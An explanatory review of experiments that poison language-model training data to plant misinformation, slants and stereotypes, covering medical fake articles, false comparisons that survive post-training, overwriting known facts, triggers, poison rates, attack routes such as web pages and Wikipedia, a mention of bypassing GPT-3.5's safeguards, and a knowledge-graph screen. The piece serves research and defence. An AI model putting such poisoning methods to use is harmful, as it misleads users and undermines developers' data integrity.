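# Planting Stereotypes and Misinformation in Language Models by Poisoning Their Training Data: The Experimental Evidence

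## How text shapes a language model, and what poisoning that text means

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the poisoner wants. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on text, most of which comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Some poisoning aims to make a model produce gibberish or drop its safety rules. Other poisoning aims to make a model repeat a false claim, lean towards an ideology or attach a stereotype to a group of people, which is harder to notice because the model otherwise works normally.

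### Learning to predict the next token

Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows in some real text, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that this token gets slightly more probability next time. Over a whole corpus, the procedure tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

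L = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, and the sum runs over all tokens in the corpus. The formula doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is", and 90 of them continue with "Canberra" and 10 with "Sydney". The probabilities that minimise the loss on those sentences are 0.9 for "Canberra" and 0.1 for "Sydney". If someone adds 200 sentences that continue with "Sydney", they become 0.3 and 0.7. This arithmetic is only a first approximation, because a real model also generalises from related sentences and the surrounding text affects each prediction. Still, it suggests that an obscure subject might be an easier target than a famous one, because there are fewer accurate sentences to outnumber.

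Researchers also use these probabilities to measure the effect of poisoning. They check which of two competing answers the model gives the higher probability, a measure called likelihood preference. The test is sensitive, but its results are fairly weak evidence, because the relative probabilities of the two answers can shift even if the model still produces neither when it writes freely.

### The stages of training, and who could reach them

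Developers train a language model in stages, which differ in how much text they use and who can access it. Most companies say little about their data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes all the training data for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the size and source of the data at each stage.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token of a huge text corpus, which takes weeks or months and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produces a "base model" with a broad store of information. Olmo 3's corpus contained 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. So anyone who can get text onto a web page, even one they don't own, has some chance of getting it into a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through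 Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies comment sections as a way in. But developers discard most of the web documents they collect. The Olmo team kept 9.7 billion of 252.6 billion after filtering out junk and removing duplicates.

Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a finished model on new text, for instance by a hospital that wants a model versed in medicine. The plausible poisoner at this stage is someone who writes for the specialist collection or helps assemble it, and that collection is usually far smaller than the web. Experimenters like this stage because it costs less than training a base model. Base-model training took over 90% of the computing power for Olmo 3, whose 32-billion-parameter version would have cost about $2.75 million at rental prices, so few academic groups can repeat a full run with and without poison. Researchers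 instead poison small models, or poison a finished model through continued pretraining and treat that as a stand-in for poisoning a full run.

Post-training is all the training that then turns a base model into an assistant. One part is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of requests and good answers. *Olmo 3* used about 2.27 million such examples for its reasoning model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations often rely on crowdworkers or open-source contributors for this data and have trouble vetting it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) names external contractors as another possible route for an attacker, but adds that the feasibility of infiltrating them is less well studied. Ordinary chatbot users have less opportunity to plant text. The Olmo team took about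 83,000 requests from a collection of real chat conversations but had another model write new answers, so a user who planted something there would have controlled only the request.

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and trains the model to favour the better kind. An annotator could poison this data by swapping the marks. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reviews one such attack, in which flipped preferences made a model's answers needlessly long. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, however, a strong model wrote the better answer in each of the 200,000 pairs and a weak model wrote the worse one, so no annotator marked them. A poisoner would have had to tamper with one of those models or with the requests.

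Pretraining is an outsider's best opportunity to poison a model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also distinguishes pretraining from later stages, where attacks work but assume access that ordinary web users lack. The drawback is that the poison may not persist through all the training that follows.

### Poisoning, triggers and poisoning without a trigger

The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "data poisoning" for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples, and "model poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that researchers disagree about what counts as poisoning. Some use the word only when a victim trains on bad data with the victim's own methods, while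 others include cases where the attacker runs the training and hands over a finished model. The second kind of attacker has much more power, so we can learn little from such experiments about what someone could do by posting text online.

Two other sources of biased or false output can be mistaken for data poisoning. One is ordinary dataset bias, a slant or error that a model picks up from text nobody planted for that purpose. The other is retrieval. Many chatbots fetch web pages while they answer, and they can repeat a false claim from a page without having learned it in training.

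Much of the research concerns triggers, which are words, phrases, topics or styles in a prompt that switch on the planted behaviour. Early attacks used odd strings of characters. Fendley and colleagues distinguish these from triggers that depend on meaning or form, such as a sentence structure. Abbas and colleagues used a dialect as the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so routine tests can miss the planted behaviour.

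Triggerless poisoning changes the answers for every user. Fendley and colleagues call this case an "identity trigger", because the function that would add a trigger to the prompt leaves the prompt unchanged. It is the obvious choice for someone who wants to mislead the public, since the poisoner can't control how people phrase their questions. It is also easier to detect, at least for a tester who asks about the right subject. Triggerless poisoning can be hard to distinguish from poisoning with a trigger. For example, a false claim about a drug comes up only when somebody asks about the drug, which makes the drug's name look like a trigger. One way to tell is to ask the same question in different words. If that reliably gets the correct answer, some feature of the original wording is working as a trigger.

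### A false fact, an ideology, a stereotype

A false fact is the easiest target to score, because an experimenter can look up the right answer. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a poisoner who floods the training data with the claim that some compound cures cancer. An experimenter can count how often the model repeats the claim, or compare the likelihoods it assigns to the true and false versions.

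An ideology is a consistent slant across many questions, and no single answer needs to be wrong. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) treats propaganda as biased speech that may be true or false. Fact-checking each answer can therefore miss the slant. Measuring it requires many questions, a scale on which to place the answers, and a baseline from before the poisoning, since models usually have some slant to begin with.

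A stereotype attaches a trait to a group. To test a model for stereotypes, experimenters give it two prompts that differ only in the group they point to and check whether the answers differ. Abbas and colleagues, for instance, gave their models the same content in African American Vernacular English and in Standard American English. Experimenters also need a way to judge whether an answer is demeaning. Many experiments use another language model for this, a model judge, which may have biases of its own.

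Some experiments fit none of these well. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor, with pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. Such a preference is an opinion rather than a checkable fact, but it is hardly an ideology. What works for one target may not work for the others, because a false date takes one sentence to state, while a political outlook has to show up in answers to questions the poisoned text didn't cover.

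### How much poison: rates and counts

The poison rate is the poisoned share of the training data, and the poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents or examples. Take a poison rate of 0.001% in a corpus of 100 billion tokens:

100,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000,000 tokens

At 500 tokens each, that is about 2,000 short articles, the size of a well-known experiment with medical misinformation. The same percentage comes to something very different at each stage of training, as the figures from Ettinger and colleagues show. (Midtraining is their name for a smaller round of next-token training between pretraining and post-training.)

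| Stage | Data used for Olmo 3 | 0.001% of that data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 59 million tokens, or about 119,000 short articles |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 1 million tokens, or about 2,000 short articles |
| Instruction tuning | 2.27 million examples | 23 examples |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs | 2 pairs |

A poison rate also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens, so comparing percentages from two experiments requires knowing which unit each one used. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus but 0.11% of the documents, because encyclopedia entries are shorter than the average document there. The gap is much wider for planted comments. Those that Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, while the average web page in the Olmo collection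 has about 840 tokens. If one page in a thousand carried one such comment, the poison rate would be 0.1% of documents but only about 0.006% of tokens.

Even a properly labelled poison rate doesn't account for how much accurate text the corpus contains on the same subject. At the same poison rate, two thousand false articles about a drug would be 98% of the training articles about it if the corpus held only 50 accurate ones, and 0.1% if it held two million.

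### From Tay to controlled experiments

Poisoning is older than today's language models. NIST dates the first attacks to 2006, against a system for recognising computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. The best-known early case with a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day after it posted racist messages. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) lists Tay as a real instance of data poisoning, but that label may not fit. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), some of the tweets reportedly came from users who asked Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires no training. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it did not describe.

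Most anecdotes about chatbots saying false things can't show the cause. It may be planted text, but it may also be an honest mistake that is common on the web, a page the system has just fetched, a leading question or invention. A controlled experiment rules out most causes other than planted text. Researchers train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one, the matched control, gets truthful or neutral items in place of the poison. They then ask both copies the same questions. They also know the poison rate, which outsiders can't know for most commercial chatbots.

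Wallace and colleagues ran an early experiment with such a comparison. They added 50 poisoned examples to the 67,439 used to train a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, a poison rate of 0.07%. The trigger was a film title that appeared in none of the 50 examples. The researchers had started with sentences containing the title and used a search procedure to replace words until the title was gone but the effect remained. After training, the program classified 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. When the poisoned examples did contain the title, it classified 100% of the negative test sentences as positive. Making a language model write negative remarks about a smartphone was harder. Adding 150 concealed examples to roughly 50,000 online comments made nearly 20%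 of the model's outputs negative.

A year later Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov moved closer to propaganda with what they called "spinning". They trained a program that summarises news articles to write positive summaries whenever an article mentioned a chosen name. With the name present, 65.3% of its summaries were positive, against 41.2% for the original program on the same task, and they overlapped with human-written summaries almost as much as the original's did. On patents, the spun program reached 91.7%, but spinning made less difference there because the original already scored 83.6%.

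These numbers probably overstate the attack's success, because the program that counted positive summaries had also steered the training. It counted one summary as positive only because it called an escaped lion "badass". The attackers also controlled the training, so the main experiment was model poisoning. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then used the spun model to write slanted summaries for a training set, and found that the spin could carry over to a clean model that someone else trained on them.

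## Experiments that plant false claims in pretraining data

The early experiments with film reviews and news summaries tested programs that each did one narrow task. To learn what false text on the web could do to a chatbot, researchers have to mix it into a pretraining corpus and train a language model on that corpus from scratch. Two groups have done this with false claims. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first such test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, using wrong answers to questions such as which of two continents is larger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used fake medical articles in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*.

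| | Alber and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3 billion and 4 billion | 604 million to 7 billion |
| Training text | 31.4 billion and 104.7 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Poison rate for false claims (tokens) | 1% down to 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Form of the poison | Fake medical articles | Short chats |
| Post-training | None in the main experiments | Instruction tuning, then preference tuning |
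| Measure | Clinicians' judgement of generated text | Likelihood preference |

Neither experiment measured how often a finished chatbot tells its users the planted falsehood. In the medical experiment, people read what the models wrote, but those models were not trained as assistants. Zhang's group trained its models as assistants but mostly compared probabilities.

### Medical misinformation in The Pile

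The Pile is an 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources, popular with developers of language models. Alber and colleagues first sorted the sources by whether outsiders could add unvetted text to them if someone rebuilt the collection today. They classed seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They classed Wikipedia as stable, although they conceded that vandalism of its less popular articles may go unnoticed. Most mentions of medical concepts came from PubMed's abstracts and papers, which outsiders can't easily add text to, but many came from Common Crawl.

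The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to write the poisoned articles and easily bypassed its safeguards against writing medical misinformation. They generated 5,000 articles for each targeted term, or 50,000 for each of three domains (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications). The articles imitated research papers and averaged 600 tokens. Generating 50,000 of them cost less than $100.

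The researchers then trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained a poisoned model for each of three domains at two poison rates, 0.5% and 1% of training tokens. They fed the fake articles directly into training in place of some text from The Pile, rather than posting them online, so the experiment skipped the stages at which a developer might have filtered the articles out.

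These doses were large. At the 1% rate, an average of 10,484 of the 1,048,576 tokens in each training batch were poisoned, or about 315 million over 30,000 batches. But 50,000 articles of 600 tokens contain only 30 million tokens, so if each model drew only on the articles for its own domain, it saw each article about ten times. A developer who removed duplicates would probably have prevented this repetition.

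The researchers tested the lower poisoning rates only on vaccines. At 0.001%, the 4-billion-parameter model's training data contained about 2,000 fake articles across 100,000 batches, or about one every 50 batches, so repetition can't explain the result at that rate.

These were all base models, so the researchers gave them the opening words of a sentence about a medical concept, such as its symptoms or treatment, and let them write at least 30 more tokens. Clinicians then judged whether each passage could harm a patient, without knowing which model had written it. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describes the prompts as adversarial, which is misleading because they were ordinary phrases. However, more than half of the openings for vaccines concerned risks, side effects or safety, which makes alarming continuations more likely. The clean model got the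 same openings, so the comparison is fair, but the harm rates don't show how often a patient with everyday questions would encounter harmful text.

### The 4.8% rise

The best-known result comes from the lowest dose of misinformation. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers as saying that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The misinformation articles cost $5 to generate. The 4.8 percent figure could mean that harmful passages became 4.8% more common, say rising from 10% to 10.5% of passages, or that their share rose by 4.8 percentage points, from 10% to 14.8%.

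The reported P value shows fairly clearly that the 4.8% rise in harmful text is in percentage points, not relative to the clean model's rate. Babatunde Carew, who summarised the paper for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, gives the P value as 0.03836. Suppose the clean model wrote harmful text in 10% of passages. With a one-tailed test for a difference between two proportions, a rise of 4.8 percentage points would produce that P value if reviewers had read about 300 passages from each model. A relative rise of 4.8% would have required about 25,000 from each, and the reviewers read only hundreds. The effect is therefore much larger than many readers would assume from "4.8 percent".

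The result is also shaky. Its P value of 0.038 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also treats the passages as the sample, but the researchers wanted to measure the effect of training on poison. Two models trained on identical data can differ somewhat because of the random order of the text and the random starting weights. With only one clean model and one poisoned model, the researchers can't tell how much of the 4.8-point gap is due to such chance differences. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* averaged over three training runs for this reason, though its poison made models write gibberish and contained no false claims.

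The results at other doses make the effect more believable. According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, over 10% of answers contained wrong information at a poison rate of 0.01%, and over 7% were harmful at 0.001%. These may be increases over the clean model rather than shares of all answers, and the second figure may belong to a smaller model than the 4.8%, so we shouldn't subtract the 4.8% from it to get a clean rate. But harm rose with the dose, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone. The poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about medical topics that the fake articles hadn't targeted. Perhaps they had learned something general about how bad medical papers read, in addition to the particular claims.

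The clean model was trained on ordinary Pile text in place of the poison, so the poisoned models' training data contained both more false claims about vaccines and more machine-written pseudo-research about them. A control trained on the same number of accurate articles, written by the same model in the same style, would separate the effects of these two differences. I expect the false claims account for most of the effect, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

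Some accounts of the study misstate which models it involved. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the work took place, describes the team as injecting misinformation into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". For LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers calculated that a similar attack would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. The calculation applied the same 0.001% to a bigger corpus, and nobody tried the attack.

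### Benchmarks and remedies that failed

The researchers also tested their models on five standard medical benchmarks, made up of questions from licensing and entrance exams, questions about research abstracts, and two medical sections of a general knowledge test. They averaged each model's answers over every order of the options so that a habit of favouring, for example, the first option would not affect its score. TechSpot quotes their finding that the poisoned models' performance was "comparable to control models across all five medical benchmarks". The researchers took this as evidence that the usual tests miss poisoning.

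They are probably right, but this result is weak evidence. A benchmark can reveal damage only if the clean model can answer the questions, and models this small may have been guessing. Zhang and colleagues trained a clean 7-billion-parameter model on about as much text as the larger medical model, and it scored 25% on a difficult school science test, about what guessing would give because most questions have four options. The Pile contains far more medical text than most corpora, so the medical models may have done better on their own subject, but 1.3 billion parameters is very few for a licensing exam. The benchmarks also cover all of medicine, while the poison concerned a handful of terms. The two general-knowledge sections have only 272 and 265 questions, so sampling error alone is around 5 percentage points in either direction.

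Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on models that had already been poisoned, and none significantly reduced harmful output. They tested two of them on the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.001% poison. One was an instruction before each prompt to follow evidence-based medicine, and the other was retrieval, which placed the most similar of 23 million PubMed abstracts before the prompt. They tested the third remedy, further training on 16,407 medical questions and answers, on one with 0.1% poison.

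The lack of a significant reduction in harm is weak evidence that the remedies failed. If it took hundreds of passages to detect the harm from 0.001% poison, a test of the same size would most likely have missed a remedy that removed half of it. The instruction was unlikely to help anyway, because a model without instruction tuning treats an instruction as more text to continue. The researchers acknowledged that results may differ for models that can follow instructions. The retrieval test was tiny, with only nine different abstracts used for 20 completions.

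### Checking the output against a knowledge graph

The remedy that did work leaves the poisoned model as it is and checks what it writes. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form of triplets: one concept, a relationship, and another concept, such as a drug, "may treat", and a disease. The researchers used BIOS, which other researchers had compiled automatically from the PubMed collections. After removing synonyms they had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. The screen works as follows:

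1. GPT-4 reads a passage and extracts its medical claims as triplets.
2. A small language model called MedCPT, trained on searches of PubMed, turns each concept and relationship into a list of 768 numbers, such that terms with similar meanings get similar lists. The program uses these to find the nearest terms in the graph. "Lung cancer" can thus match "lung carcinoma". If an exact match exists, the program discards the inexact ones.
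3. The program looks up whether the graph contains the matched triplet. If so, the claim passes.
4. For claims with a negation, the program reverses the verdict.
5. If a claim fails, the program flags the passage as potentially harmful.

The fourth step is needed because the graph lists almost only positive relationships. For example, the statement that aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain) is correct, and its nearest match is "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke". The graph does not contain that triplet, so without the reversal the program would mark the statement as false.

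The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, a measure known as sensitivity or recall. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, was 80.3%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (0.803 × 0.919) / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

F1 ignores how many harmless passages the screen correctly let through, and the screen did badly on these. The paper's supplement also reports an accuracy of 78.1%, which is the share of all passages the screen classified correctly. These figures are compatible only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful. Out of 1,000 passages, then, about 715 were harmful, and the screen caught 657 of them. It wrongly flagged about 161 of the 285 harmless ones, or 56%.

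That matters outside the experiment, where most of what a medical chatbot writes is presumably harmless. If 50 in 1,000 answers were harmful and the screen performed as before, it would flag about 46 harmful answers and about 537 harmless ones. A hospital couldn't block that many answers, but it might still use the flags to decide which ones need a second check.

The likely cause is missing facts, since a true statement fails if the graph doesn't contain it. The researchers rejected another database, the National Institutes of Health's UMLS, because it offered no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Gaps can also cause the opposite error. If the graph doesn't list a drug's real side effect, a claim that the drug doesn't cause it will pass. In a simulation that used triplets from the graph as true claims and altered copies as false ones, F1 reached 0.993. But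 the simulation assumed perfect extraction and a graph with no gaps, so it doesn't show whether faulty extraction or missing facts cause more of the errors.

NYU Langone says the screen runs in near-real time and is easy to deploy on consumer-grade hardware. That can apply only to the matching and lookup, because GPT-4 did the extraction in the main experiments. The screen doesn't depend on where a false claim came from, so it can catch an honest mistake or an invention just as well as a planted claim, but it can't show whether a model has been poisoned.

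### False comparisons after post-training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive when a developer turns the base model into an assistant. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, with the software and data mixture of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full collection. They then applied instruction tuning for helpfulness and safety, followed by preference tuning on the same datasets. They assumed an attacker who can add documents to the corpus but can't control their order or influence post-training.

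Three of their four attacks used a trigger. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, had no trigger and used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. For each pair of products, they chose at random which one the model should prefer, such as Boeing over Airbus. For the factual comparisons, they always chose the wrong answer, for instance that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote 50 questions for each comparison and two answers to each question, one in favour of each side. The researchers put 40 of the questions, with the planted answer, into the training data and kept the other 10 for testing.

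They counted the attack as successful on a held-out question whenever the model assigned the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. They then subtracted the success rate of an unpoisoned model of the same size, because a model with no consistent preference between Boeing and Airbus would still favour the planted answer about half the time.

After both rounds of post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than the clean ones did, by at most 25 percentage points, for both products and facts. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size for this attack. We don't know how much of the effect post-training removed, because they didn't score the models on it beforehand. For the base models they give only examples, such as a 7-billion-parameter model that argued for HP printers over Epson ones when asked about high-volume printing.

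The scoring rule records which of the two answers is more probable, but not how far the poison shifted the probabilities. Poisoning counts as a complete success if it lowers the true answer's share of the two answers' combined probability from 51% to 49%, but as having no effect if it lowers that share from 99% to 51%. An increase of 20 points could therefore come from large changes in what the model would say or from tiny changes on questions where the two answers were already almost equally likely.

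There is some evidence that poisoned models can state falsehoods in their answers. When asked whether Texas is bigger than California, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model that had been through all its post-training answered that Texas is slightly smaller, and gave false areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. Texas is more than 60% larger. The researchers chose this example as an illustration and didn't count how often their models wrote such answers.

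### How strong the poison was, and how weak the models

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data, but they split those 100 million tokens among 100 comparisons. Each comparison got about one million tokens on average, or 0.001% of the training data. The lowest dose of vaccine misinformation in the medical experiment was about the same.

The poisoned text had little variety. One hundred comparisons with 40 questions each make 4,000 exchanges. At a generous 100 tokens per exchange, that is only 400,000 tokens of distinct text, so the average exchange would have had to appear about 250 times to fill the budget. Some copies differed in layout, because the researchers wrote the poison in the chat formats of five existing models, but the model was still mostly seeing the same exchanges repeated rather than a rumour in many people's words.

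The chat format also helps the attacker. The test uses the same format, a user's question followed by an assistant's answer, so the poisoned model didn't have to transfer a claim from an article or a forum post to a conversation. The researchers avoided their own models' exact post-training format, since a real attacker might not know it. But ordinary misinformation doesn't come as labelled chats, and a filter could look for such labels. The fake medical articles were more realistic in this respect.

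The experiment tested false beliefs only at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. People sometimes wrongly cite the 0.001% rate in its abstract, which applies to an attack that makes a model write gibberish when it sees a trigger. The researchers chose that attack for the lower rates because it was their most potent. They argued that 0.1% is practical because an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the original OLMo corpus, and so poison about 0.27% of the corpus. In the Olmo 3 corpus, where Wikipedia's share is far smaller, the same edits would come to less than 0.003%.

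The models in both experiments were small by today's standards, and less capable than their parameter counts suggest. On eight general benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 51%, while a fully trained OLMo with 1 billion parameters averaged 56%. Olmo 3 was trained on about 59 times as much text as that 7-billion-parameter model. A model trained on more text has seen many more accurate statements about Mount Everest and may retain them better, but it may also learn a claim more quickly when it has seen it only a few times. I don't think either experiment shows which effect matters more.

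### Attempts at replication

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment in full. Graf and colleagues came closest. They reused three of the product comparisons and measured the shift in preference before and after instruction tuning. About 40% of the shift remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. If this trend continues, the attack would be less effective on larger models, though the experiment tested only brand preferences. The result also fits poorly with the earlier finding of no clear pattern by size. The two teams used different post-training data, which may explain the difference, and likelihood preferences are noisy enough that one of the findings may be due to chance.

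*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes a related test in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on poisoned medical data. Fine-tuning attacks require access to a much later stage of training and a far smaller dataset than pretraining attacks do, so this test can't confirm that 2,000 articles scattered through a web-sized corpus would have an effect.

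*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments on OLMo-style models of four sizes, trained from scratch. The poison was random text in one set of runs and unwanted switches into French in another, so neither set tested false claims. The researchers measured the poison's effect at several points during training and found that a model's sensitivity depended on both its size and how far its training had progressed. If the same is true of false claims, earlier experiments that stopped after 5% of a normal training run may overestimate or underestimate the effect on fully trained models, and we can't yet say which.

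## Experiments that overwrite facts a model already knows

Training a model from scratch on poisoned text exposes it to the true and false versions of a claim during the same stretch of training. But companies also update finished models through continued pretraining, and by then a model has already learned, for example, that Paris is the capital of France. A poisoner who targets an update has to overwrite such a fact, which the model probably learned from far more text than anyone could plant.

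Continued pretraining can overwrite facts a model already knows because the loss is computed only on the new text. If every new sentence about the capital of France names Marseille, shifting the weights towards "Marseille" reduces the loss, however many old sentences named Paris. The old text affects the new training only through the starting weights. Developers can counter this forgetting by mixing some older text into the new training data.

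### Fifty-two facts and their false counterparts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether repeated falsehoods can displace facts that almost everyone agrees on. They took general-knowledge questions from a list that psychologists use and added others on mathematics, chemistry and translation. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as Paris and Marseille, or 7 and 8 for the square root of 49. GPT-5 suggested the wrong answers and a researcher checked them. The team then produced short texts stating one answer or the other in the style of a social media post, an encyclopedia, a news report, a forum or an academic paper. The full dataset covers 212 items, but cost limited the training experiments to 52.

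The researchers used four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained them further on data in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were true statements.

The training corpus contained only texts about the tested facts, so these percentages should not be read as shares of a web corpus. A poison rate of 50% means that half of the new evidence about a fact was false, whereas poisoning half of a web corpus would take an unrealistic amount of false text. Each run lasted about 11,600 steps of at most 1,024 tokens, or at most about 12 million tokens, of which up to about 6 million were poisoned at the 50% rate. In an update of 10 billion tokens, the same false texts would make up about 0.06% of the tokens, but whatever the other text said about Paris could weaken their effect.

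Some of the planted texts weren't false. In the hockey example, where "ball" replaces "puck", two of the five published samples are about street hockey, which people often play with a ball. A model could learn a true association between hockey and balls from those two samples.

### Measuring how strongly a model prefers an answer

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Churina and colleagues measured how much more probable one answer was than the other, using the log-likelihood difference:

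ΔLL = LL(correct answer) − LL(incorrect answer)

LL is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an answer, given the question. For an answer of several tokens, it is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. A positive difference means the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false one, and a negative difference means the reverse.

Suppose that before the update a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Marseille" 0.03. With natural logarithms,

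ΔLL = ln 0.60 − ln 0.03 = −0.51 − (−3.51) = 3.00

so "Paris" is 20 times as probable. If the update changes the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.40, the difference becomes −2.30 − (−0.92) = −1.39, and "Marseille" is now four times as probable.

The measure tends to favor shorter answers because each extra token usually lowers the total. "Cluster headache" is therefore at a disadvantage against "migraine" even before any poisoning. Comparing the same pair before and after training mostly avoids this problem.

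### How many answers flipped

The researchers also let the models write answers and counted how often they gave the planted falsehood, which they call the flip rate. The figures fell considerably between the first version of the paper and the revision of February 2026:

| Poison rate (examples) | Flip rate, 2025 version | Flip rate, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21–28% | 5–9% |
| 50% | Over 60% for most models | 27–33% |
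| 90% and 100% | 79–91% | Over 55% |

In the abstract of the 2026 version, Churina and colleagues attribute flip rates above 55% to poisoning of "50–100%", but their results show such rates only at 90% poisoning and above. At 50%, at most about a third of the answers flipped. The difference matters because a poisoner could match the amount of accurate text on a subject far more easily than outnumber it nine to one.

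The change between versions makes the exact percentages hard to trust, but in both versions the flip rate rises steeply with the share of new texts that support the false answer. The revised figures also suggest that prior knowledge still affects what models answer, because when the new texts were split evenly between the two answers, the models mostly didn't adopt the false one. The narrow ranges at 10% and 50% suggest that larger size gave models little protection.

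Answers that didn't flip weren't always correct. At the 10% rate, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the planted answer 8% of the time and the correct one 64% of the time. The other 28% of its answers were ambiguous, meaning they matched neither. Nine out of ten training texts had stated the truth, so the training itself probably caused many of the ambiguous answers.

After only 100 steps of training on nothing but falsehoods, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that 5 × 6 is 25. By then it had processed 400 short sequences, or about eight per fact. The model's answers on individual facts tended to flip abruptly between one saved copy and the next. Churina and colleagues think that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a threshold, and they compare this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have heard repeatedly. The abruptness may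 also have a more mundane explanation, because a model that usually writes its most probable answer will switch suddenly when one answer overtakes another, even if the probabilities have been drifting steadily.

### Late layers and partial repair

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 24 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 36 in the 3-billion-parameter one. To find the layer where the false answer began to outscore the true one, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the numbers inside the model after a given layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. The preference at each layer is the score of the true answer's first token minus the score of the false answer's first token.

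In the 3-billion-parameter model, the shift towards the false answer happened mainly in layers 25 to 36. When asked which land animal is fastest, an early copy of the model ended with a preference of about +4.5 for the cheetah. A heavily poisoned copy still favoured the cheetah at layer 24 but ended at −11.5, favouring the tiger. Averaged over all 52 questions, the final preference was between +3 and +4 at the 10% poison rate, −1.5 at 50%, −4.5 at 90% and −7.3 at 100%. Even at 100%, the researchers found that the poisoning failed to overwrite some facts.

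Churina and colleagues suggest that poisoning may leave the stored knowledge largely intact and damage the step that turns it into an answer. The averages don't support this well, because in the middle layers they were close to zero even early in training. The lens therefore detected hardly any preference for the truth in those layers that poisoning could have preserved. The early copies are also imperfect baselines, since they had already trained on poison for at least 100 steps and some facts had already flipped.

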